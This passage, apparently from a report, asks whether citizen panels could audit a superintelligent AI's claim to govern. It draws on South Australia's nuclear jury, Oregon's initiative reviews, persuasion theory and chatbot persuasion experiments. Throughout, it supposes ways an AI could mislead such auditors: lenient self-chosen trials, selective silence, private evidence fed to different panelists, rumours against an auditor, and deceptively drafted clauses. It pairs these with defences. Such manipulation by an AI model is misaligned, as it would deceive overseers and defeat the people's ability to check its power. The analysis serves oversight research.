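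Some of these jobs are easier to check than others. Members who doubt that the legal text matches what they decided can ask an outside lawyer, perhaps one chosen by the minority. They can also ask for separate votes, as the French members did. An estimate of what would happen to hospitals or the economy without the AI's rule is much harder to check, and it could matter more to the vote than anything else the panel hears. If no human expert can reproduce the estimate, members would have to trust the party they are auditing.

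## South Australia and Oregon: panels that judged interested parties' claims

The French conventions wrote their own proposals, but panels in South Australia and Oregon had a job closer to an audit, because they had to judge claims from parties with a stake in the outcome. In South Australia, a government interested in importing nuclear waste put its case to a very large citizens' jury. Such juries normally have 20 to 50 members, hear witnesses and write a report. In Oregon, about two dozen citizens questioned the campaigns for and against a proposed law before the state voted on it.

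### The nuclear waste proposal

In May 2016 a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) recommended that South Australia pursue a business storing and burying other countries' used nuclear fuel. It also told the government to find out whether there was "social consent to proceed". newDemocracy Foundation's project page, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement*, describes the aim of the consultation that followed as deciding whether there was "broad social consent" to continue.

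newDemocracy, an Australian organisation that designs citizens' juries, oversaw the process. Its research director, Carson (2017), in *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, describes two stages. A first jury of 52 people read the royal commission's report and picked out the subjects that the whole state ought to discuss. After several months of public events, workshops and online comments, a second jury of 328, including some of the original 52, met in Adelaide for six days over three weekends.

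The second jury had to decide under what circumstances, "if any", the state could take other countries' nuclear waste. The words "if any" allowed jurors to reject the idea, and on 6 November about two-thirds did. The rest were willing to take it further on certain conditions. The government dropped the plan the following year.

### One study behind the economic case

The royal commission had commissioned only one business case, from the consultants Jacobs MCM. Parliament hired NECG, a group of nuclear-industry specialists, to examine it, and NECG published its findings in *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016).

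Jacobs had assumed that customers would pay A$1.75 million a tonne to dispose of 138,000 tonnes of used fuel, or about A$240 billion in total. The project would cost about A$145 billion, or A$1.05 million a tonne. The state would make roughly A$0.70 million a tonne, but it would lose money if the price fell to A$1 million.

No customer had agreed to a price. Jacobs had inferred one from what countries expected to spend on burying their own waste. Its main estimate of what they would pay, including transport, was higher than six of the seven national cost estimates it drew on. It also assumed that half the available market would sign up, and NECG found little to justify choosing half rather than a quarter or three-quarters. Germany made up about a tenth of that market and was about to ban exports of its waste.

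NECG concluded that it would be "premature" to judge the project's viability from this study alone. But it called the study an acceptable starting point and thought the project might well be profitable. A later summary, NECG's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report* (2019), recommends settling the cheapest and most decisive questions first, because the original plan involved six years of work costing several hundred million dollars before anyone decided whether to build.

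The jurors never saw this review, because it is dated five days after their verdict. They had already said in their report that they could not give an informed answer on the economics because the forecasts rested on unsupported assumptions. The specialists largely agreed with them about this, but wanted more investigation, while most of the jurors wanted to stop.

Besides their economic objections, the jurors wrote that they lacked confidence in the royal commission's findings and in the government's ability to manage such a project. They also wrote that Aboriginal elders had refused their consent and that the government should accept the refusal. An AI could face the same objection even if its 70% figure were correct, because a panel may think that the consent of a particular group matters more than the total.

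### How the jurors chose their witnesses

The jurors picked most of the witnesses themselves, from a booklet listing 160 people with short biographies. *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (Manning, 2016) says that a reference group of 12 organisations had selected the names, and that five opposed the plan while only a couple supported it. Manning, a political scientist, testified to the jury and wanted the state to keep investigating the idea. According to newDemocracy Foundation's *Choosing Expert Speakers*, government employees also had considerable input.

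Late on the second day, jurors added 40 more names, without biographies. Each juror then got five red stickers to put beside the people they wanted to hear, and some put all five beside one name.

None of the witnesses the jurors chose could explain the financial model, so democracyCo, the firm running the sessions, added three of its own. One juror told InDaily that he felt "a little bit manipulated" (*Nuclear jurors question witness selection process*, 2016). The firm's chief executive replied that jurors themselves had asked about the economic modelling and the health effects of radiation, and that nobody they had voted for covered these subjects.

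Supporters of the plan thought the bias was against it. One of the added witnesses, the economist Mike Young, had chaired the committee that advised the royal commission on its economic modelling. By Manning's account, Young had 12 minutes to explain the plan and its economics, while economists who opposed it had more than 100 minutes over the day. A leading critic spoke after Young, who had no chance to reply. Heard (2016), in *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list*, objects that an economist is not necessarily competent in every branch of economics.

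Heard's objection is reasonable, but the critics didn't need to know the right price for storing nuclear waste to point out that no customer had agreed to the study's price. The imbalance in speaking time is more troubling. The jurors' view of the business case was defensible, but they had heard mostly from one side and might have reached the same view of a sound business case.

Three days before the verdict, jurors had another reason for doubt. In a question recorded in Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2016), Mark Parnell cited a radio report that two of the study's authors were the president and vice-president of an association promoting underground storage of nuclear waste. Parnell wanted the jury to postpone its verdict until it knew more. SBS reported that Kevin Scarce, who had led the royal commission, denied any conflict of interest. A juror can weigh a fact like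 this without understanding the financial model. If a panel were judging an AI's own rule, everybody would know that the AI had an interest in the verdict, but they might not know which of the human experts praising its plans depended on it for money or research.

The government also weakened its own case. newDemocracy had advised it to ask the public open questions rather than promote an answer, but much of the material its agency handed out promoted one. Jurors showed this material to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. On the first day, speakers mostly explained how the royal commission had worked, although jurors wanted to know what the state would build. A more skilful sponsor would have avoided both mistakes and might have aroused less suspicion, even with an equally weak case.

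### Was the jury unrepresentative, or swayed?

Manning suspects people who hate everything nuclear were more willing to give up three weekends than people who were indifferent or mildly in favour. Carson thinks recruitment was remarkably free of skew and that about 5% of jurors held strong views, about the same share as one would expect in the wider community.

Five per cent of 328 is about 16 people, while two-thirds is about 219, so committed opponents can't have produced the majority by their own votes. A milder skew among a larger share of the jurors could have. If the state had been evenly divided and the meetings had changed nobody's mind, a two-thirds majority would have required opponents to be twice as likely as everyone else to accept the invitation. That is plausible, since graduates were overrepresented by more than two to one among the volunteers for the British climate assembly.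 Neither Carson nor Manning reports how jurors would have voted on arrival. The organisers of the Korean nuclear poll asked members for their initial views and set a quota based on them, which makes the Korean result much easier to interpret.

Jurors may also have put pressure on one another. Some began wearing red dots on their name tags to show they would vote no, and newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Jurors told Manning that opponents dominated the jury's online forum. A rumour also spread that newDemocracy's founder stood to gain from a nuclear industry through his family's company. In fact, the company had been a large investor in solar power and had sold that investment in 2014. The organisers did not correct the rumour because they were afraid of seeming to interfere, and Carson is still unsure whether that was right. An AI that wanted to discredit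 an honest auditor could start such rumours with little effort, and the auditor would face the same dilemma over whether to correct them.

With hindsight, Carson would have held seven separate juries of 40 to 50 people around the state, each choosing its own witnesses, and brought them together only at the end. This design would suit an audit well because if the juries heard different experts and still reached similar verdicts before they met, no single faction or witness could have been responsible for the agreement.

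### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

In Oregon, citizens can propose laws and put them to a statewide vote. The legislature set up the Citizens' Initiative Review as a trial in 2009 and made it permanent in 2011. The non-profit Healthy Democracy drew panels of 19 to 24 registered voters by lottery, with quotas for traits such as party, age and education. Communication Currents reports that private donations paid for the reviews, so neither campaign sponsored a panel.

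The fullest evaluation is *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, by Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015). They observed panels, surveyed members and voters, and checked the panels' statements. Gastil had proposed citizen review boards of this kind in a book years earlier, so he was not a detached observer.

The review lasted five days at first and four from 2014. In the 2014 version, panelists started with a list of claims, mostly written by the two campaigns. They looked for contradictions between the campaigns and turned these into questions. Advocates from both sides then appeared together in three sessions, on why the measure was on the ballot, what it contained and what effects it might have. This let each side challenge what the other had just said, which the earlier format had not allowed.

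On the last day, the panelists chose and edited their key findings and wrote the best arguments for and against. In earlier years, panelists wrote arguments for the side they supported. In 2014 the organisers randomly assigned panelists to a side, and observers thought this made them focus more on what voters needed to know and less on winning. In the statewide Oregon reviews, the one-page statement went into the official pamphlet sent to voters.

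In 2010 and 2012, panels also heard from neutral witnesses, who confirmed or debunked the campaigns' claims, or said that nobody could predict a measure's effects precisely. Most 2014 panels had no neutral witnesses. The share of panelists who felt they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision fell from 90% in 2010 to 71% in 2014. The loss of neutral witnesses may have contributed, but the 2014 reviews were also a day shorter and covered harder subjects.

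### Errors that the panels let through

Gastil and colleagues compared every assertion in nine statements with the text of the measure, the evidence given to the panel, and other public facts and law. Three of the nine came from trial reviews in an Oregon county, Colorado and the city of Phoenix. On average, 98% of the sentences in a statement contained no errors.

| Measure | Panel's vote | Voters' decision | Sentences free of error | Problems |
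|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer minimum sentences, Oregon 2010 | 21–3 against | 57% for | 100% | None |
| Medical marijuana, Oregon 2010 | 13–11 for | 56% against | 100% | None |
| Private casinos, Oregon 2012 | 17–7 against | 71% against | 96.6% | Wrong figure for the lottery's share of revenue |
| Corporate tax refunds, Oregon 2012 | 19–5 for | 60% for | 100% | None |
| Ban on genetically modified crops, Jackson County 2014 | 14–6 for | 66% for | 97.5% | Wrong about lawsuits |
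| Open primary elections, Oregon 2014 | 14–5 against | 68% against | 100% | None |
| Labels on genetically modified food, Oregon 2014 | 11–9 against | 51% against | 91.3% | A labelling rule that did not exist; an opinion among the findings |
| Labels on genetically modified food, Colorado 2014 | 11–9 for | 66% against | 100% | None |
| City pensions, Phoenix 2014 | 11–8 against | 57% against | 96.9% | An opinion among the findings |

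The errors were few but not trivial. The casino panel wrote that the state lottery would get 25 cents of every dollar of casino revenue. It would have received 20 cents, because the measure required casinos to pay the state 25% of their revenue and gave the lottery four-fifths of that. The Oregon food panel wrongly said that the measure would require labels on food that was not genetically modified. The Jackson County panel warned that anyone could bring a "frivolous" lawsuit against a farmer, although the measure did not authorise baseless suits and state law penalises people who bring them.

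All three statements conflicted with the text of the measure, which anyone in the room could have read. The casino error made the proposal look more generous than it was, so the opposing campaign had a strong reason to get it corrected, but evidently didn't. Opponents therefore can't be relied on to correct even simple factual errors.

The two food-labelling reviews, which took place within weeks of each other and shared some advocates, suggest that how organisers run a panel matters a great deal. In Oregon, facilitators departed from the agenda, time ran short, and panelists were sometimes unsure what they were voting on. Half of them felt they had definitely learned enough, compared with 85% in Colorado, where the statement had no errors. An AI might be able to make a panel miss something just by making the schedule confusing.

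The Oregon panel voted 11–9 against food labelling, and the Colorado panel voted 11–9 for it. A random sample of 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, so chance alone could explain the difference.

The accuracy score counts false sentences but not omissions, so a statement could score 100% and still leave out the most important fact. In 2014, panelists lost some important information by removing claims that contained statistical mistakes or biased wording instead of correcting them.

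### When a panel turned against a popular law

The best evidence that a lay panel can test an interested party's claims comes from the 2010 review of Measure 73, described in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making* (Gastil, 2017). The measure raised the minimum sentence for certain repeated sex crimes from 70–100 months to as much as 300, and set a minimum of 90 days in jail for some repeat drink-drivers. A phone survey that September found support of 67–73%. After five days of testimony, the panel voted 21–3 against the measure.

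If 67% of the public were in favour, a random group of 24 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing only three supporters. Volunteers may differ from the public, but hardly by that much, so the hearings must have changed many panelists' minds. Gastil reports that the hearings exposed possible consequences that even the law's supporters had not fully considered. The Oregon verdict is stronger evidence than the South Australian one because we can compare it with a measure of opinion and both campaigns had a proper hearing.

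Gastil and colleagues then studied whether the panel's statement influenced other voters. In an online experiment, reading it doubled the number of people who were at least leaning against the measure. A phone survey found an equally strong association between reading the statement and opposing the measure, but its overall results were mixed. People who choose to read such a statement may also differ from those who don't. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote.

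Reading a statement also made people better informed. In tests of the five 2014 statements, readers answered 44% to 65% of factual questions correctly, while people who had not read one answered 34% to 50% correctly. Gastil and colleagues found that the average gain was larger than the knowledge gap between voters with a high-school education and those with a college degree. But only 36% of Oregon's voters read a statement that year.

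*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger test, again found that readers gained knowledge, and that those with more faith in deliberation gained more. It found little sign that readers accepted only the facts that suited their side. If this held for an audit, a panel that found a flaw in an AI's case could inform people who had not taken part, though it would be less successful with those who distrusted panels.

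### If the claimant knows more than its critics

Oregon's panels had several advantages in finding weak claims. Rival campaigns had a reason to expose each other's mistakes, the earlier panels could turn to neutral witnesses, and all the panels could check much of what they heard against a written law. The South Australian jury also heard from determined critics, but it got no independent review in time, and the central claim was about what foreign governments would pay many years later.

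Plenty of people would campaign against an AI's rule, but they might not know enough to be much use in an audit. The critics in South Australia succeeded partly because Jacobs had left an obvious gap by assuming a price that no customer had agreed to pay. A superintelligence would be unlikely to leave such a gap. It could give a reason for every assumption and an answer to every objection, and some of those answers might be wrong in ways that no human critic could detect. Other AI systems might make better opponents if they were independent of the one being audited.

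Human campaigners also tend to be poor at addressing a panel. Gastil and colleagues saw them treat panelists either as ordinary voters, giving too little detail, or as fellow experts, using too much jargon. Advocates who appeared at several of the reviews on genetically modified food hardly changed their presentations. An AI could adjust its explanation to each member's knowledge and worries, which would help it inform them but also make it more dangerous as an advocate.

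Independent specialists would lose much of their value. NECG's reviewers could call Jacobs's prices optimistic because they knew what other countries expected to pay for their own repositories. No one has comparable experience of government by a superintelligence. Specialists could still check the AI's sources and arithmetic and compare its earlier forecasts with what happened. They could also tell the panel that nobody can predict a policy's effects, as some of Oregon's neutral witnesses did. That is good advice about a human campaign's claims, but a superintelligence might be able to predict those effects, and a panel that followed the advice would then ignore a true claim.

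Panels would be most reliable on claims they can check for themselves. For example, a panel can read the document that sets out the AI's powers and see whether it lets voters dismiss the AI. But the panel might still miss the text's consequences. Panelists reviewing Measure 73 found consequences that its supporters had overlooked, but a superintelligence would overlook far less. It could deliberately draft a harmful clause that looked harmless to the panel and to every lawyer the panel consulted.

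A panel can also refuse because the claimant has not proved its case, as most of the South Australian jurors did. This requires no expertise, so it works against a claimant of any intelligence. But a very suspicious panel would reject true claims too. Suppose an AI's claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the panel rejects 90% of false claims and 80% of true ones. A rejection then raises the probability that the claim is false only from 50% to 53%. If the panel rejected just 20% of true claims, a rejection would raise it to 82%. An auditor therefore has to know both how often a panel accepts good evidence and how often it rejects bad evidence, and neither South Australia nor Oregon supplies both figures.

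Even a panel with an excellent record on both counts can judge only the claims it receives. An AI could tell the panel only things that were true and easy to check, and leave out facts that would have changed members' minds.

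## What a panel can learn from evidence the AI selects

An AI that tells only the truth can persuade a panel to approve arrangements the panel ought to reject, even if every member reasons perfectly. Economists have worked out the limits of such persuasion.

### Choosing a test that bad arrangements often pass

Suppose a panel is judging an AI's claim that people would endorse some arrangement once they had learned about it and thought it over. Call the arrangement good if the claim is true and bad if it is false. Before seeing any evidence, the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that the arrangement is good. It will approve if that chance reaches 50%, so without evidence it would reject. The AI seeks approval whether the arrangement is good or bad.

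The AI offers to try the arrangement in a few towns. It publishes the design in advance and commits to reporting the result honestly. The trial is short, so some faults may not show up. The panel knows that a good arrangement always passes and that a bad one passes with probability 3/7.

In 100 such cases, 30 arrangements are good and all of them pass. Of the 70 bad ones, 30 pass and 40 fail. After a pass, the chance that the arrangement is good is therefore

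0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which just reaches the panel's bar, so the panel approves. It approves 60% of the time, and half of those approvals are wrong. The AI has not lied, and the panel knew that it had chosen the trial to win approval.

The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor choosing how to investigate a defendant. The paper also shows why the prosecutor, or here the AI, can't do better. A rational panel's beliefs after the evidence must average out to its initial belief of 30%. The panel needs a belief of at least 50% to approve, so it can approve in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. A trial that always revealed the truth would win approval only 30% of the time.

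The trial doesn't make the panel more accurate. Without it, the panel rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. With it, the panel correctly rejects the 40 cases that fail and correctly approves 30 of the 60 that pass, so it is still right 70% of the time. But it now errs by approving bad arrangements instead of rejecting good ones.

A panel that considers a wrong approval nine times as bad as a wrong rejection should set its bar at 90%. The AI would then need a much stricter trial and could win approval in at most a third of cases, with one approval in ten wrong. The panel would be right about 97% of the time, but by its own weighting it would do no better than if it rejected everything, because 3.3 wrong approvals per 100 cases count as much as 30 wrong rejections. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a more drastic defence, in which the panel commits to rejecting anything it isn't certain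 about. This forces the AI to reveal everything, but the panel would have to reject an arrangement even when it was 95% sure that approval was right. If no trial could provide certainty, it would reject every arrangement.

Asking the AI about many things at once helps only a little. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions and wants a person to answer yes to as many as possible. If the answers are unrelated, the person does no better than guessing from her prior beliefs. If they are related, she can do better, but she never gets more than one and a half times as many right as she would have unaided. In their best example, which has six questions, the gain is about 26%.

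### What the lenient trial depends on

The AI has to be able to commit to the trial and to an honest report. If it could announce a pass whatever happened, the panel would ignore the announcement and reject. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same courtroom example and notes that the prosecutor values being able to commit. An auditor might require the AI to register its trials in advance, as medical journals do for drug trials. Registration would prevent false reports, but it would also give the AI the credibility it needs, and the AI could still design a lenient trial. The auditor would do better to design the trial itself. If only 10% of bad arrangements passed, the panel would be right 93% of the time.

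The AI also benefits from being the only source of evidence. A pass raises the panel's belief that an arrangement is good only to the 50% needed for approval, so, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, even a little extra information would be useful. Suppose the panel has an independent check that gives the right answer only 60% of the time. If the AI kept its original trial, an unfavourable check after a pass would lower the panel's belief to 40%, and the panel would reject. An AI that knew about the check would therefore choose a stricter trial, which only two-sevenths of bad arrangements pass. Now 50 cases in 100 pass, 30 of them good, so a pass raises the panel's belief to 60%. An unfavourable check lowers it to 50%, and the panel still approves. Because the AI had to allow for the check, the panel is right 80% of the time instead of 70%, even though the check never changes a decision.

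What the panel learns also depends on whether it answers a yes-or-no question or chooses a point on a scale. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician choosing a policy on a scale. Suppose a panel is similarly choosing how much authority to give an AI, from none to total. The AI wants more than is best for people, but the amount it wants rises with the amount that is best. If the amount it wants rises by more than half a point for each point the best amount rises, the AI does best by revealing everything, even if it wants far more than is best. If it rises by less than half a point, the AI does best by revealing nothing. Asking how much authority to give could therefore get the panel much better evidence or none, depending on how far the AI cares about the same facts as the panel.

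Some evidence suggests that people and language models behave as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), a single person supplying information chose a noisy test, and the person receiving the result generally followed it. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), language models argued for claims taken from human debates. Stronger models persuaded better and adapted what they disclosed in ways that fit the theory. Training that rewarded successful persuasion made even a small model more persuasive. But the audience was another language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an AI would persuade a human panel.

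### Why more members may not help

A large group can be far more accurate than its individual members. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if 151 members each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 99% chance of being right.

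Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether 60% of the public would agree to something after deliberating. It also requires people's errors to be independent, which they aren't if everyone has read the same misleading document. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. She should suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the jurors' errors were independent, she couldn't use the first ten votes to predict the eleventh.

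In their model, the truth influences the evidence and the evidence influences the votes. Adding jurors makes it more likely that the majority will read the evidence as an ideal observer would, but an ideal observer can be misled too. Suppose that the members of a panel all read one briefing, that it points to the wrong answer 30% of the time, and that each member reads it correctly with probability 60%. The AI's lenient trial misleads exactly this often, because 30 of the 100 cases are bad arrangements that pass. The majority is right if the briefing is sound and most members read it correctly, or if the briefing is misleading and most members misread it. For 151 people, that gives

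0.7 × 0.994 + 0.3 × 0.006 ≈ 0.70

| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 51 | 93% | 67% |
| 151 | 99% | 70% |
| 1,501 | Almost 100% | 70% |

Even a unanimous vote may be only weak evidence that the arrangement is good. Suppose again that the chance of its being good is 30% before the vote, and that the shared briefing is the result of the lenient trial. By Dietrich and List's formula, unanimous approval by an enormous panel raises that chance only to 50%, the same figure a single person would reach by reading the result perfectly. If the panelists' errors were independent, the same vote would make it practically certain that the arrangement was good.

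Mistakes in a shared briefing are a worse problem than the resemblance between members of the same discussion group, which widened the margin of error in the Korean calculations. An auditor can make up for that resemblance by convening more groups, but adding groups won't correct mistakes in a briefing they all read.

The auditor needs more sources of evidence. If three groups each had a briefing that misled 30% of the time, independently of the others, and each group was large enough to read its own briefing correctly, the majority of the three would be right 78% of the time. With seven groups, like the seven separate juries that Carson proposed after South Australia's nuclear inquiry, the figure would be 87%. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, a computer simulation, also found that representing subgroups equally can help a jury when the subgroups have access to different information.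 But if seven groups of witnesses all got their facts from the same AI, they would count as only one source.

Letting the AI give each member different evidence in private would be even worse. Suppose it gives all 151 members a favourable result if the arrangement is good. If the arrangement is bad, 85% of the time it gives a favourable result to 76 members chosen at random and an unfavourable one to the other 75. The rest of the time, everyone gets an unfavourable result. Members know these odds. A member who receives a favourable result can work out that the arrangement is about 50% likely to be good, so she votes for it. The panel then approves about 90% of the time, and two-thirds of its approvals are wrong. Each member is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only about 40% of the time, because when the arrangement is bad, the AI usually misleads just enough members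 to form a majority.

The trick works only if members vote on their own results without comparing them. If any two members found that their results differed, they would know the arrangement was bad. A very careful member could also see through the trick alone, by noticing that the others would split evenly, making her vote decisive, only if the arrangement was bad. An auditor could therefore require the AI to give all its evidence to the whole panel, or at least let members share what it tells them.

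### Treating silence as bad news

A sceptical panel can sometimes make an AI reveal evidence it would rather hide. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) and a paper by the economist Sanford Grossman from the same year study sellers and others who can withhold facts but can't fake them. Suppose the panel knows that an AI has interviewed a large sample of citizens, but not what share said they would consent. The share could be 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely beforehand. The AI wants the panel to believe the share is as high as possible. It can publish the interviews, which the panel can verify, or say nothing.

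If the AI never published, the panel would assume the average, 60%. But an AI that had found 70% or 80% would gain by publishing. Silence would then mean 40%, 50% or 60%, which average 50%, so an AI that had found 60% would publish too. That would lower the average for silence to 45%, so an AI that had found 50% would also publish. Only an AI that had found 40% would have no reason to publish, so the panel could infer 40% from silence.

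For this to work, the panel must know that the interviews took place and which result the AI would like, and it must be able to check whatever the AI publishes. Suppose instead that there's only a 50% chance that the AI interviewed anyone. Silence might then be innocent. An AI that found 60% or more would still publish, but one that found 40% or 50% would keep quiet, and the panel's best guess on hearing nothing would be

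(0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 50) / 0.7 ≈ 56%

An AI that had found 40% support would thus persuade a rational panel that the figure was probably about 56%, simply by saying nothing.

A panel auditing a superintelligence usually wouldn't know what evidence the AI had. It could ask for interviews it had heard about, but the AI might also have inferred people's views from their private messages, or simulated the arrangement's effects, in ways nobody on the panel had imagined. If the panel counted every conceivable missing study against the AI, it would have to reject an honest AI that had never carried out those studies. An independent record of the data the AI collected and the studies it ran would help, because members would then know what to ask for. They would also need to understand the evidence well enough to check it, because otherwise the AI could describe it however it liked.

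Scepticism also doesn't help against a lenient test. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a sender who sees the result privately and may withhold it, but whose statements must be verifiable and whose choice of test is known to the receiver. The possible outcomes are the same as before. The panel would treat silence as a fail, and the AI would still win approval 60% of the time. Pressure to disclose can bring out only the findings of the test the AI chose to run.

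### Getting evidence from rivals

A panel that doesn't know what evidence to ask for can't count on a rival of the AI to tell it. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between sources is not generally enough when the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, though a shrewd and well-informed one may not need competing sources at all.

Competition between AIs can work very well in favourable conditions. Suppose the lenient trial example also includes a rival AI that aims for rejection, and either AI can commission a further trial that settles the question. If the panel is about to approve without being certain, the rival gains from a decisive trial, because it would turn some approvals into rejections. If the panel is about to reject an arrangement that might still be good, the first AI gains from one. One of the AIs therefore has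 a reason to commission the trial whenever the panel is uncertain, so the panel learns the truth. Approvals fall from 60% to 30%, and all of them are correct.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds, though, that competition has an ambiguous effect in general on how much information comes out. Competing suppliers are guaranteed to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded when, roughly, each can add whatever it likes to the evidence the others provide. Human critics of a superintelligence might not meet this condition, because they could suspect that its trial was lenient and still be unable to run a better one.

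Wu and Ye's experiment supports the hopeful view for human suppliers. Two competing people who disclosed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than one person did alone. Adding competitors can help further. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models suppliers who each want a customer to choose their own proposal. In the model, each supplier reveals more about its own proposal as the number of suppliers grows, and reveals everything when there are infinitely many.

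Rival AIs might have goals besides winning. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) work out when several badly aligned AIs can serve a person as well as a single AI that shares her goals. Their main requirement is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to hers. In their example, each medical AI has two goals: helping patients recover and getting doctors to prescribe its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company has an AI in the market, the preferences for particular drugs cancel out, and the average goal is the patient's recovery.

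Suppose two AIs each get a point when the panel is right. The first gets another point when the panel approves, and the second gets another when it rejects. Averaged across the two AIs, the extra points come to half a point whatever the panel decides, so the average score varies only with whether the panel is right, which is the panel's own goal. If both AIs got the extra point for approval, no weighting of their scores could remove the bias. Both might well favor approval if they expected to share power under the arrangement, or if one company had trained them to promote it. In the lenient trial example, the second AI would then have no reason to provide a decisive trial, and the panel would still approve 60% of the time.

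Collina and colleagues tested the requirement on survey data and found that a mixture of language models' answers matched individual people's opinions better than any single model's did. That is encouraging for ordinary political questions, but models that disagree about taxes or immigration could all favour giving AI more power, and a mixture of them would too.

They also prove a result for a person who tries all the AIs and then relies only on the one that serves her best. The AIs compete to be chosen, which pushes them to be useful. This version needs fewer assumptions about the evidence, but the AIs' goals must still average out to something close to hers, and she must be able to tell how well each AI would serve her. A panel could compare the AIs' forecasts on questions whose answers later became known. It could do this for the question of whether people would consent to an AI's rule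 only if somebody had already put a similar question to a public that the AIs had not influenced.

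## Experiments on how far AI persuades individuals

The panels in those models reason perfectly, so an AI can persuade them only by choosing what evidence they see. Real people may also be persuaded by an argument because it is fluent or long. Since 2025, several large experiments have measured how much AI changes people's opinions in one-to-one conversation.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

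The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that had been told which side to argue, then rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

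Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about nine points. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
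| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same selection with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which draft reply would persuade the person most, and used its predictions to select replies. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A panel might therefore face skilled AI persuaders unconnected to the AI it is auditing.

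Tailoring arguments to the person helped little, even when the model knew their starting opinion and reasons for it. The amount of information mattered much more. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the strategies they tried, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

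More claims also meant more false ones. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims rated accurate from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a model using all the most effective methods together would move opinion by 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed, with about 30% of its claims being inaccurate.

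False claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A superintelligence might be able to make just as many claims without the errors, which would leave fact-checkers nothing to correct. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The auditor would also have 3,750 claims to check if each member of a 150-person panel had one conversation with 25 checkable claims, although many would be repeats.

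### Voters and campaign adverts

In another 2025 study, published in Nature, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by two or three points out of 100. Political advertising, by a realistic estimate, changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The AI had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on existing supporters.

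In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and views shifted by more than ten points. One likely reason is that most people had firm opinions about Harris and Trump but had hardly thought about psychedelics. Rule by an AI would be even less familiar, so a panel's views on it might also shift easily.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video. In its first experiment, with 12,988 Americans, the video raised the share who would let illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 13.5 percentage points, and four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. The chatbots had the advantage of length, as they typically wrote over 600 words, while a speaker in a 30-to-60-second video has time for perhaps 150.

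The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and 6,157 people. Each chatbot argued against the person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8.

Chen and colleagues found that the instruction to use facts, which had worked well in the Science study, made no difference overall, and for GPT-5 it cut the persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The chatbots' use of sources and numbers had no clear relationship to how far people moved. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest relationship, but the researchers did not assign these at random, and a chatbot may make them mostly to people who are already being persuaded. An auditor who watched for only one technique could easily miss the one that was changing people's views.

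### Does AI persuade better than people do?

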